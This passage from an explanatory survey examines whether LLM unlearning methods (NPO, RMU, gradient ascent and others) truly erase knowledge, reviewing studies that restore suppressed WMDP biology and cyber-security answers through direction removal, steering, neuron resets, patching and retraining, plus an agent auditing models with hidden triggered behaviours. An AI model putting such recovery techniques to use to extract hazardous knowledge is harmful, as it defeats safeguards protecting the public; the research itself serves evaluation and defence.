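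*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a replacement for the gradient ascent loss, known as NPO. It comes from a method that trains chatbots on pairs of replies, one better and one worse. NPO keeps only the worse reply, which is now the answer to be forgotten:

L_forget = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the current probability of the answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. The logarithm of a number above 1 is positive, so this loss can't fall below zero. Differentiating it shows that NPO pushes each answer in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by

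w = 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

At the start, p equals p₀ and w is 1. With β = 1, w drops to 0.2 when the answer's probability falls to 1/9 of its original value, and to 0.02 when it falls to 1/99. NPO therefore gives less weight to answers that the model has almost stopped giving. As β approaches 0, this reduction disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

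Easing off protects the model's other abilities, but it depends only on the output, and an answer can vanish from the output while most of its trace remains. For example, we can add a second matrix B after the linear memory W. B starts as the identity matrix, which passes everything on unchanged. The score for Paris is then v₁·BWk₁. Training that lowers this score subtracts some of v₁k₁ᵀ from W, which weakens the trace, and an equal amount of v₁v₁ᵀ from B, which builds an output filter. When a fraction m of the trace is left in W, B also lets through a fraction m, so the score is m². The network stops answering when m² drops below one half, at m ≈ 0.71. W still holds 71% of the trace at that point, so Paris is above the threshold in the hidden product Wk₁.

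Without B, the same training could only have changed W, and continuing it would have deleted the pair exactly. With more layers, more of the trace survives. If nine such matrices follow the memory, each needs to lose only 7% of its strength along v₁, and W keeps 93% of the trace. Real networks are less symmetrical, but they have dozens of layers that can each lower an answer's score.

### Scrambling a whole topic

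Gradient ascent and NPO both require examples of what the model should not say. Another well-known method requires only texts on the forbidden subject. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method along with the test mentioned earlier, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing a list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions cover related knowledge, such as what someone would need to learn first. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker.

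Their method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Before training starts, the developer picks a layer and draws a random vector u of length 1, which then stays the same throughout. The two parts of the loss are

L_forget = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over texts on the forbidden subject

L_retain = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over harmless texts

where h is the model's internal state at the chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's state on the same text, and c is a large number. On forbidden subjects, training pulls the state towards one large, meaningless vector. On everything else it holds the state where it was. No answer appears anywhere in the formula, so what the model learns is to recognise a subject and disrupt its own processing of it.

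RMU greatly lowered scores on the benchmark and left general ability mostly intact. Li and colleagues also reported that neither linear probes nor adversarial attacks could recover the knowledge, and concluded that the method was robust.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) compared the model Zephyr-7B before and after unlearning with RMU. On questions the model was meant to stop answering, the two versions had similar internal states up to layer 8, the layer RMU targeted. There the states suddenly diverged, and the length of the state vector jumped. The unlearned model answered these questions with gibberish.

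They estimated one noise direction for biology and one for computer security by running both models on a few forbidden prompts from each field and averaging the difference between their activations at the last token. Then they removed both directions from the unlearned model's activations. Its replies became coherent again, and it regained about 71% of its lost accuracy in biology and about 45% in computer security.

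These directions came partly from the original model, which could answer the questions. But one or two directions can't store separate answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so the recovered answers must have come from the unlearned model's own weights.

The remaining gap is harder to explain. In one case the repaired model wrote fluently that no answer was known, although the original model had given one. Arditi and Chughtai suggest that RMU overwrote part of the knowledge. Its training had changed the vectors v_i that MLP neurons add to the residual stream in the sum from Geva and colleagues, but not the patterns k_i that activate the neurons. A neuron that once contributed useful information on a forbidden subject would now add noise, and removing the noise would not restore that contribution. Their first attempts to test this were inconclusive.

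### Six unlearned versions of one model

In August 2026 an independent researcher repeated the test on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two of the versions used ILU, an addition meant to help unlearning survive later training, and one, IDK-AP, had learned to say it didn't know. Before unlearning, the model answered 73.2% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. In one experiment, the researcher removed a direction built using Arditi and Chughtai's method. In another, the researcher trained each version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

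| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | With a direction removed | After mathematics training | General knowledge before and after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 47.3% → 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | no confirmed gain | 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% |
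| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | no confirmed gain | 44.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% |

Removing a direction restored 57% of the lost accuracy for RMU, 61% for RMU with ILU, 64% for NPO and 19% for IDK-AP. Random and matched directions had no significant effect. For some methods the researcher reported the best of 16 settings, which should add only two or three percentage points on a test of more than a thousand questions.

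The mathematics problems contain no virology, so they can't have taught the model the missing answers. Yet training on them brought the RMU model back to 69.5%, recovering about 92% of what it had lost. If RMU had overwritten that knowledge in the Llama model, training on mathematics should not have restored it. Most of the gap that remained after Arditi and Chughtai removed the direction therefore also looks like blocking, at least in this model and for biology. GradDiff's gain is weaker evidence, because that model's general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing and recovered at the same time.

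The researcher first checked whether refusals explained the missing answers. In the RMU version with ILU, removing a refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but accuracy on the biology questions did not rise. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. In the other versions, the refusal direction was unclear or the text was too garbled to judge. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, turning down a refusal feature restored the answers.

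A model can pick the right one of four options without knowing the answer, so the researcher had the repaired models explain their choices. Among sampled answers that had changed from wrong to right, the reasoning supported the answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. In the rest, the text contradicted the choice, made no sense or gave no support for it. A fairer comparison than 100% is the rate for questions these models had answered correctly all along. That rate was only 63% for RMU and 60% for RMU with ILU, because unlearning had damaged the models' ability to explain anything on the subject.

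Luck also explains some of the unsupported answers. A model that scores 53.9% and guesses whenever it doesn't know an answer would know about 38.5% of the answers and guess another 15.4% correctly, so more than a quarter of its right answers would be guesses. The samples were small, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between choosing an answer and being able to justify it. That gap was widest for NPO, whose score more than doubled when the researcher removed a direction, although the model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt.

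### A topic switch and a late block

In the second part of their study for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons responsible. They tested public *checkpoints* (saved copies of a model's weights) that other researchers had trained to forget the computer security part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures.

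The usual way to score the 1,987 questions is to list four options and see which letter the model picks. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, but a model that always picked A would also score about 25%, however much it knew. The researchers therefore also removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 checkpoints still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

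*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested that models had successfully forgotten information, but altered questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

Ranking the right answer first on most questions is well above the 25% expected from guessing. But a model retrained without the forget set would also rank some right answers first, for instance where the wrong options sound less plausible, so the score doesn't show how much knowledge was hidden.

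Shone and Dunlap found two mechanisms that stopped the checkpoints from answering. In the first, text about computer security disturbs the model's calculations, much as a backdoor trigger would. RMU's loss explicitly trains for this kind of disturbance. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way, so their scores were a poor guide to what the weights still held.

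The second mechanism blocks the answer late in the network. In checkpoints made with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simpler variant of NPO) and TAR (a method designed to resist later retraining), the answer seemed to form partway through the layers and then be blocked shortly before the output. The block came from neurons active on all kinds of text. Unlearning had raised their activations to 3 to 50 times the normal level, and to hundreds of times that level in TAR.

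Blocking answers by strongly driving neurons that fire on all text is likely to disturb everything the model writes. This could be why the NPO version of Llama in the August test produced nonsense on every subject, although nobody has examined its neurons.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing unlearning methods suppress sensitive outputs at the decoder, the last step before the words appear, while the hidden states keep the knowledge. This description fits the late block well but the topic switch less well, because the topic switch's disturbance sets in before the answer has formed, so the hidden states may not contain the answer even though the weights do. A logit lens should be able to read an answer held back by a late block, but with a topic switch an investigator has to remove the disturbance first.

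The researchers did that for two methods, K-FADE and CUT. K-FADE, from *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), changes the weights to suppress the forbidden outputs while altering the model's other outputs as little as possible, and had matched RMU at lowering WMDP scores. In both methods, questions about computer security pushed the internal state in one common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. The starting shares were below half, which suggests that these checkpoints were not among the 14, so the other nine can't all be counted as cases of deletion.

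This account relies on reading what neurons do, which Shone and Dunlap also tested on models whose hidden behaviours were known. They had an AI agent blindly examine 68 small add-ons that change a language model's behaviour, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. Given only the model's outputs, the agent identified 40% of the hidden behaviours. This rose to 61% when it could also steer the model along the directions that the extra training had changed most, and to 75% when it could read neurons as well. One model had learned to bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. The behaviour never appeared in testing because none of the prompts mentioned that year, but the agent with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts.

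### Could the repair have imported the answers?

Shone and Dunlap also restored answers by resetting neurons to their state before unlearning. In several checkpoints, resetting a few dozen of the model's approximately 460,000 MLP neurons was enough for some of the suppressed answers to be ranked first again.

This is more suspect than removing a direction, because it copies something from a model that knew the answers. Resetting every changed weight would rebuild the original model, and its right answers would not be evidence about the unlearned one. The result is interesting only because it involved a small number of neurons.

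But capacity alone can't rule out that the reset supplied the answers, because even a few dozen neurons can hold them. Each neuron has about 12,000 weights in models of this size, so 50 neurons have about 600,000, while specifying the right option for all 1,987 questions takes fewer than 4,000 bits. Resetting activations separately for each question wouldn't rule it out either, since each answer takes only two bits and 50 activations can easily carry that.

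The same few dozen neurons are unlikely to store the answers to many unrelated questions, because a single fact often seems to depend on at least that many. In the first part of the study, Shone and Dunlap tried to remove 18 facts from a model, and for 15 of them they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons. When they disrupted the neurons that link *One Hundred Years of Solitude* to Gabriel García Márquez, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. A few dozen neurons could more easily suppress the answers to many unrelated questions at once. The late-block neurons looked like they did this, since they are active on every kind of text. Still, choosing the right one of four options requires less information than recalling a name, so a partial trace might be enough.

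Three changes to the experiment would make importing much less plausible. The researchers could choose the neurons using half of the questions and test them on the other half. They could set each neuron to its average value on ordinary text instead of the original model's values, since an average contains nothing about a particular question. Or they could copy the same neurons into a model that never learned the material and see whether it answers. The results for K-FADE and CUT already avoid most of this problem, because removing a direction copies no weights from the original.

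### Measuring how deep the forgetting goes

Lee and colleagues compared unlearned models with a model that had never been trained on the forget set, a comparison the WMDP studies lack. Their facts were about invented authors, so they could train one small Llama model on all the facts and another on everything except the forget set. They then applied eight unlearning methods to the first model.

Their test uses patching between models. They take the internal state of the never-trained model at one layer, just before it would produce the answer, and copy it into the fully trained model. If the answer's log-probability drops, the full model must have held something at that layer that the never-trained model lacks. Call the drop Δ₁. They then copy in the unlearned model's state instead and call that drop Δ₂. At each layer

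erasure = Δ₂ / Δ₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The overall score averages this over the layers where Δ₁ exceeds 0.05, giving more weight to layers with a larger Δ₁. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model's states help no more than those of a model that never had it. As a check, Lee and colleagues tested models that had never seen half of the forget set, and they scored between 0.46 and 0.50.

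The table gives the score for the version of each method that did best on the usual measures.

| Method | What the training does | Depth of erasure |
|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | Teaches the model to reply "I don't know" | 0.251 |
| GradDiff | Combines gradient ascent with training on retained data | 0.515 |
| NPO | Lowers the answer's probability, easing off as it falls | 0.619 |
| RMU | Pulls the internal state towards a random vector | 0.667 |
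| IdkDPO | Teaches the model to prefer "I don't know" to the answer | 0.686 |
| SimNPO | Works like NPO but without the original model as a reference | 0.739 |
| AltPO | Rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.816 |
| UNDIAL | Trains the model on its own predictions, adjusted to play down the answer | 0.871 |

A score of 0.77 best separated models trained on the facts from models that never saw them, and only AltPO and UNDIAL exceed it. The others mostly fall in between, with a trace that is weaker but still present. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes suppressing behaviour from weakening internal representations, and places most gradient-based methods in the first category. Judging by their scores, GradDiff and NPO also weakened the representations somewhat, much as training the linear memory weakened W while building the filter.

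RMU's score of 0.667 may overstate how much it erased, because copying a state full of noise into a healthy model would lower the answer's probability even if the unlearned model's weights still held the fact. A high score also doesn't rule out remaining traces of the forget set. UNDIAL scored highest, but its outputs still made it easy to tell that the model had been trained on that set.

Lee and colleagues also show that reading a model's internal states can make a fact seem missing when only its format has changed. In an IdkDPO model trained to forget the phrase "historical fiction", the logit lens showed no trace of the phrase between layers 7 and 13 and gave an overall erasure score of 0.801. Patching gave 0.209, because the full model's later layers could still use states that the lens could not decode.

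A single method can change a model more deeply for some questions than for others. In one IdkNLL model, yes-or-no questions scored 0.624, while questions about names, book titles and biographical details all scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a plain "yes", so learning to say it changes the layers that encode the answer. "I don't know" doesn't contradict a person's name in this way, and for questions about names the training changed little except the output.

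## Does steering bring unlearned facts back?

Most of the answers recovered in the WMDP tests were to multiple-choice questions with four options. A harder test is to ask an unlearned model an open question, steer it, and see whether it names the forgotten fact. *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to a Llama 2 chat model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

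### Steering with anonymised questions

They used 62 short questions that the original model answered easily, such as "Who is Harry Potter's best male friend?" For each question they wrote anonymised versions, in which unrelated names replaced the telltale ones. The steering vector for a question Q is

S(Q) = A(Q) − (average of A over the anonymised versions of Q)

where A is the activation just before the model produces the first token of its answer. They added twice this vector shortly before the last layer, and only for that first token, because earlier work had found that the first token strongly affects the rest of the reply.

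The activations appear to come from the unlearned model itself, as they would in a real attack. If so, a line of algebra shows what the steering does. Call the average over the anonymised versions m. The steered state is then

A(Q) + 2(A(Q) − m) = m + 3(A(Q) − m)

Steering triples whatever distinguishes this question from its anonymised versions. If a weakened trace contributes 0.2·v₁ to the state, steering raises that to 0.6·v₁, which is above the linear memory's threshold of one half. If the trace contributes nothing, tripling it has no effect, so the vector can't insert an answer that the unlearned model had not already begun to compute. However, it also amplifies cross-talk and any guess based on the names in the question.

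The researchers sampled 2,000 answers to each question at a setting that makes unusual words more likely. They scored each answer by the frequency of its most common word, ignoring words such as "the". They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

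The AUC can be high even when the model is usually wrong. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 answers are "Ron", the correct name, and the other 1,900 are spread evenly over 95 wrong names. Each wrong name appears 20 times, so "Ron" is the most frequent answer and the AUC is 1, although 95% of the answers are wrong. The AUC shows whether someone who doesn't know the answer could pick it out of the sample.

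The AUC was 0.98 for the original model, 0.75 for the unlearned model and 0.92 for the unlearned model with steering. The unlearned model was therefore leaking answers even without steering. Steering made the right answer more frequent for many questions and slightly less frequent for a few. Nobody could plausibly guess "Ron" from the wording of the question, so the extra right answers are good evidence of a surviving trace. However, an AUC of 0.92 doesn't mean that 92% of the facts came back.

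The method failed in two other settings. One used TOFU, a dataset of questions about 200 invented authors. On 40 questions about two of these authors, steering made the right answer less frequent or left it about the same in almost every case. The other setting used ROME, a method that replaces a single fact in a model with a false one. Steering made the false answer less likely but did not bring back the true one. Right answers did appear among the likely tokens for some questions, but Seyitoğlu and colleagues attribute this to the names, since a model can guess where Tapio Kantanen is from without knowing anything about him.

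The algebra predicts that steering would also strengthen the false answer, since that answer is specific to the question too. The algebra is therefore only a rough guide to what happens once later layers have processed the vector.

### Do broad topics survive because they have many routes?

Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that the breadth of the topic explains the difference. A model can link Harry Potter to his best friend, Ron, through their school, their adventures and many articles, but it learned an invented author's birthplace from one or two simple sentences. Unlearning might remove most of the links to Ron and still leave a few that steering can use.

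The idea is plausible. If each route independently had a 10% chance of surviving, a fact with 20 routes would keep at least one 88% of the time. But the three experiments also used different models and unlearning methods. The Harry Potter facts came from the model's original training, whereas the facts about invented authors came from a short additional round of training. Any of these differences could explain the results.

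Later work suggests that a topic's breadth doesn't fully explain whether steering can recover it. A different kind of vector recovered many facts about TOFU's invented authors, so narrow facts can survive unlearning. Another steering method failed on the same Harry Potter model, so a broad topic doesn't guarantee recovery. A proper test would plant facts in one model, some stated in a single document and others in fifty, then apply the same unlearning and steering methods to all of them.

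### Subtracting what unlearning added

The successful vector comes from Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on it, and made the models unlearn the 40 questions about two authors. Their main method taught the models to prefer replies such as "I'm not sure" to the right answer.

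To avoid putting the lost facts into the vector, they built it from other authors. They took authors that the model was supposed to remember, shuffled them, and made a second copy of the model unlearn some of those instead. Then they gave the same questions about these authors to that copy and to the model before unlearning, and averaged the difference at each layer:

g = average of (state after unlearning − state before unlearning)

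They scaled each state to length 1 before subtracting, and scaled g to length 1 as well. The vector g approximates what unlearning does to a state, whichever author the question is about. To steer the model that had forgotten the two original authors, they subtracted g at several consecutive layers:

h ← h − α‖h‖g

This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The vector g came only from questions about the other authors, and the facts about the two forgotten authors can't be worked out from facts about the others. Tests for insertion require this held-out design, and it makes the result much stronger evidence of a stored trace than if g had been built from questions about the forgotten authors.

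An output filter can also explain why the anonymised vector failed on the same dataset. If the filter has reduced the signal for an answer to zero, amplifying its output doesn't help, but cancelling the filter does. This remains a conjecture because the two studies used different models.

A vector built from English questions also restored answers in the other four languages, and one built from Chinese questions recovered between 38% (Russian) and 68% (English) in Qwen, so the vector must do more than make certain English words more likely. Steering also recovered 42% to 81% after gradient ascent and 51% to 69% after NPO, depending on the language. Neither method teaches the model to say "I don't know", so steering wasn't only cancelling that learned habit.

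These figures are the best results from a search. Xiang and colleagues used the forgotten questions themselves to choose the strength α and the number of layers, and they also tried every starting layer and kept the best one. They describe the result as an upper bound on what an attacker could extract.

The bias from such a search could be large. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so a run of three can start in 26 places. If steering restored half of the 40 answers on average from every starting layer, the best of 26 independent scores would be about 16 percentage points too high. The bias would be somewhat smaller in practice because neighbouring runs share layers. Luck could turn a recovery of 40% into one of 50%, but it couldn't produce 50% from a model with no trace. The researchers also tried random vectors at every layer and got much smaller gains, although they had tuned the strength for the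 real vector.

The search also fits poorly with the assumed attacker, who doesn't know the forgotten answers and so couldn't use them to choose a strength. She could instead tune on the shuffled authors, whose answers she knows, and apply the same settings to the forgotten authors, which would give an unbiased estimate.

### Finding the direction in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, need no questions about the forgotten subject to find their directions. They subtract the original model's weights from the unlearned model's and break up the difference for each weight matrix they examine:

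ΔW = σ₁u₁w₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂w₂ᵀ + …

This is the singular value decomposition, which splits a change into separate parts, ordered from largest to smallest. The vector u_i is the direction that part i adds to the output, w_i is the input that triggers it, and σ_i is its size. They keep the output directions of the 20 largest parts from each of two matrices per layer. Then they run the model on ordinary conversations and record how strongly each direction appears. If a new input drives a direction outside its usual range, they remove that direction from the activations.

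The method can only cancel what unlearning added, such as noise, so it can't restore a deleted fact. In the linear memory, deleting the capital of France changes the weights by −v₁k₁ᵀ. The only output direction in that difference is v₁, and removing v₁ from the activations won't bring Paris back. If the method does recover a fact, that is evidence that unlearning only suppressed it.

Steering worked on the version of Zephyr unlearned with RMU. Unlearning had cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and steering raised it to 56.2%, recovering 77% of the loss. In computer security, steering recovered 39% of the loss. General knowledge hardly changed. Arditi and Chughtai had recovered similar shares in both subjects with directions built from forbidden prompts.

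The result depended on how readily the method intervened. With a strict threshold, which flagged 0.94% of ordinary inputs as unusual, biology accuracy reached only 39.7%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost to unlearning. The higher figure required a looser threshold, which flagged 8.54% of ordinary inputs.

The Harry Potter model was much more resistant to steering. Without steering, its answer about Aragog described a creature from a story about "Harry Huggins". With steering, its answer correctly identified Aragog as a giant spider from the Harry Potter series, but gave the author as R. L. Stine and the spider's origin as a planet called Hexaria. Zhong and Raghunathan think that unlearning by training on altered facts changed this model's beliefs more deeply.

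That doesn't contradict the AUC of 0.92, because the right name can be the most common word in 2,000 varied answers even when the model's single most likely reply is false. Removing directions also can't easily correct a false fact that has replaced a true one. But the evidence that the true facts were gone is thin, since the case for resistance rests mainly on examples of this kind.

### When the original model lends its activations

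Other researchers restore answers by copying activations from the original model, which can still answer correctly. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, show how easily this inserts the answer. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and another on everything except the forget set. When they gave the second copy each question and the correct answer so far, it predicted 61% of the next answer tokens, since many words in an answer are easy to guess. Copying in a single vector from the first copy, at the position used to predict the next token, raised accuracy to 100%.

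The second copy had never been trained on these facts, so the single vector must have supplied everything it lacked. Any model that can still use such a vector would pass the same test, even if it had completely unlearned the facts.

In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) copied the original model's whole residual stream at one layer, for every token, into the unlearned model. The resulting hybrid uses the original model's weights up to that layer and the unlearned model's weights after it. When they copied at layer 6 in a version of Zephyr unlearned with RMU, accuracy on 100 WMDP biology questions returned to its original level.

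RMU had changed only layers 6 to 8 of this model. From layer 8 onwards the hybrid is the original model, so its right answers are expected. The result at layer 6 is slightly more informative, because two edited layers still ran and didn't destroy the answers. Sharma and Trivedi note that the original model may have supplied the knowledge. A direction they computed from the unlearned model alone closed only part of the gap, but this partial improvement is better evidence of a surviving trace.

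The erasure score from Lee and colleagues reduces this problem by copying in the opposite direction, which tests what the unlearned model can supply rather than what it can receive. The score distinguished models trained on the facts from models never trained on them with an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.927 for a score based on the logit lens.

### Why a class is weaker evidence than a fact

The largest comparison of unlearning methods by this kind of restoration used image classifiers. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a network pretrained on a large, general image collection and trained it to sort images into ten classes. They then applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one class, which was birds in one dataset and gas pumps in another.

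They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 to 40 features that were specific to the forgotten class. For each test picture, they ran both the original and the unlearned classifier and changed these features in the unlearned one:

new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

The factor of 10 pushes features far past their original values. For example, a feature with the value 3 in the original classifier and 1 in the unlearned one gets a new value of 21.

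When Jang and colleagues did this at layer 10, recognition of the forgotten class rose back above 80% in both datasets for seven of the methods that edit an existing classifier. For one of them, SalUn, it rose from 0% to 96% on birds and to 100% on gas pumps. Four other methods resisted to varying degrees. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class.

Their twelfth method casts doubt on this conclusion. It retrains the general network without any pictures of the forgotten class, which makes the resulting network close to a never-trained control. Restoration still raised its accuracy from 0% to 99% in both datasets. The researchers attribute this to features that survive from the general training, where the network probably did learn about birds. But no picture in the retraining data was labeled "bird", so retraining can't have taught the network to connect those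 features with that label. The enlarged push probably helped to produce the answer.

Either way, a classifier that meets the usual standard of unlearning still tests positive, at least on the pictures that were meant to be forgotten. So a similar result for an edited classifier doesn't show that unlearning failed.

The task also makes it easy for steering to insert the answer. Every forgotten picture has the same correct label, so a constant push towards "bird" would score 100%. Picking one class out of ten takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, once for the whole test. In this experiment, the copied features also carry information that the original classifier extracted from the same picture. Forty questions about invented authors need many different answers, which one fixed push can't provide unless the links between questions and answers are still in the weights.

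Failures are also ambiguous. The EU-K method, which resets and retrains some layers, stayed at 0% throughout. Jang and colleagues call this deletion, but the retrained layers may just be unable to use features in the original classifier's format.

### The studies side by side

| Study | What the model had to forget | Where the vector or state came from | Controls | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
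| Seyitoğlu and colleagues | Harry Potter; two invented authors; single edited facts | A question minus its anonymised versions | Original model; unlearned model without steering | AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.92 for Harry Potter; no recovery for the others |
| Xiang and colleagues | Two invented authors | The effect of unlearning *other* authors | Random vectors | About 50% of the loss in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, at the best settings |
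| Zhong and Raghunathan | Hazardous biology and computer security; Harry Potter | The difference in weights | Test of general knowledge | 77% of the loss in biology and 39% in computer security; a mixture of true and false statements about Harry Potter |
| Sharma and Trivedi | Hazardous biology | The original model's state for the same question | Test of general knowledge; a direction from the unlearned model alone | Original accuracy with the copied state; part of the loss with the direction |
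| Jang and colleagues | One class of picture | The original classifier's features for the same picture, amplified | Classifier retrained without the class | Over 80% accuracy for seven edited classifiers, and 99% for the retrained one |

Xiang and colleagues' experiment gives the best evidence that steering can reveal specific unlearned facts, but it lacks a control model that was never trained on those facts. A model that can no longer say "I don't know" has to guess, and some guesses will be right. Before any training on TOFU, the wording of Qwen's answers already overlapped with that of the correct ones by an average of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xiang and colleagues' scoring is stricter because it checks whether two answers mean the same thing, but how often lucky guesses would pass it is unknown.

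The missing control would be easy to build, because the authors described in TOFU are invented. Kim and colleagues had already trained a model on TOFU without the forget set for their copying experiment. Subtracting g from such a model, with the same search over layers and strengths, would show how much of the 50% or 90% comes from guessing.

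## Do facts that seem gone return after a little retraining?

Further training changes a model's weights, so it can either bring back a suppressed fact or teach the fact again. To tell these apart, researchers retrain a model on some of its lost facts and test it on others. The reasoning goes back to a 1980s experiment in which a network that relearned part of what it had lost also improved on the rest.

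### Why relearning some items helps the others

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a small network to link 100 random strings of ten zeros and ones to 100 other random strings. After it learned them all, they trained it on five new pairs, which made it worse at the old ones, and then retrained it on 50 of the old pairs. Early in the retraining, the network improved almost as much on the other 50 pairs as on the 50 it was retrained on. The result was similar when they retrained it on only ten of the old pairs.

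The strings were random, so ten pairs contain no information about the other ninety. Hinton and Plaut argue that each pair depends on many weights, which all the pairs share. Learning the five new pairs moved the weights away from values that suited all 100 old pairs, and retraining on any of the old pairs moves them part of the way back.

They calculated the size of the effect for a network with one output and no hidden layer. Suppose that a random disturbance g changes the weights, and that its entries are independent with variance σ². The error on an old input a is then g·a, and the error on another old input b is g·b. A small training step of size η on a changes the weights by −η(g·a)a. Half the squared error on b therefore changes by about

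−η(g·a)(g·b)(a·b), which averages −ησ²(a·b)²

over all possible disturbances. Since a square can't be negative, the average error on b never rises, and it falls whenever the two inputs overlap. If a and b have the same length, a step on a helps b by cos²θ times as much as a step on b itself would, where θ is the angle between them.

Two random strings of zeros and ones have a cosine of about 0.5, so a training step on one pair improves another about a quarter as much as it improves the pair itself. When the experimenters retrain 50 of the 100 pairs, each of the others gains a quarter of a step's improvement from each retrained pair, or 12.5 steps' worth in total. Each retrained pair gains one full step from its own training and a quarter from each of the other 49, or 13.25. The other pairs should therefore improve 94% as fast at first, which agreed well with simulations of such simple networks.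 For ten retrained pairs, the same formula gives 77%.

Retraining on one fact doesn't help restore another if their inputs are at right angles. In the linear memory, retraining on Japan then leaves the output for France exactly as it was. Any help also fades as retraining continues, because the errors that drive the weight changes get smaller.

Unlearning targets particular facts, unlike a random disturbance, but it may suppress many of them with a single change. Suppose it leaves the linear memory W intact and multiplies every output of W by 0.1. Retraining on Japan until the network outputs Tokyo raises this factor, which restores Paris too. If unlearning had also subtracted the France-Paris pair from W, raising the factor would not restore Paris.

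### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test of unlearning on this principle. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost this fact should have ended up with the same weights after unlearning, apart from chance. In symbols,

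I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Measuring this directly would require training many models on altered histories. Deeb and Roger instead collect facts that can't be deduced from one another and split them at random into two sets, T and V. They make the model unlearn both, retrain it on T, and test it on V. Since T neither contains nor implies the facts in V, any accuracy on V above chance must come from knowledge left in the weights after unlearning. The experiment on spurious forgetting described earlier used the same design for facts that a model had lost without unlearning.

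The researchers applied this mainly to Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods: RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers. The facts came from the model's original training and included the years of twentieth-century events and WMDP questions, with overlapping ones removed. They retrained on 628 questions for up to six passes and tested on 157 others. The unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. It matters that the original was retrained too, because practice with multiple-choice questions can raise a score by itself.

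The 88% is a ratio of two accuracies, and both include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, an unlearned model with a recovery rate of 88% would score about 62%. A model that only guessed among four options would score 25%, which is still a recovery rate of 36%. If we subtract 25 points from both models' scores to account for guessing, the unlearned model's recovery rate falls to about 81%, which is still most of what it had lost.

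To check that training on T doesn't teach V, Deeb and Roger used invented people with random birthdays. They took a model that had never seen these birthdays, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best score across the 36 combinations of learning rate and training length they tried was 31.2%. Guessing gives 25%, and the best of 36 scores could easily reach 31% by luck. This control covers only the birthdays. For historical events, a model that knows roughly when a war took place can narrow down the year of a battle, so some of the recovered answers may be educated guesses.

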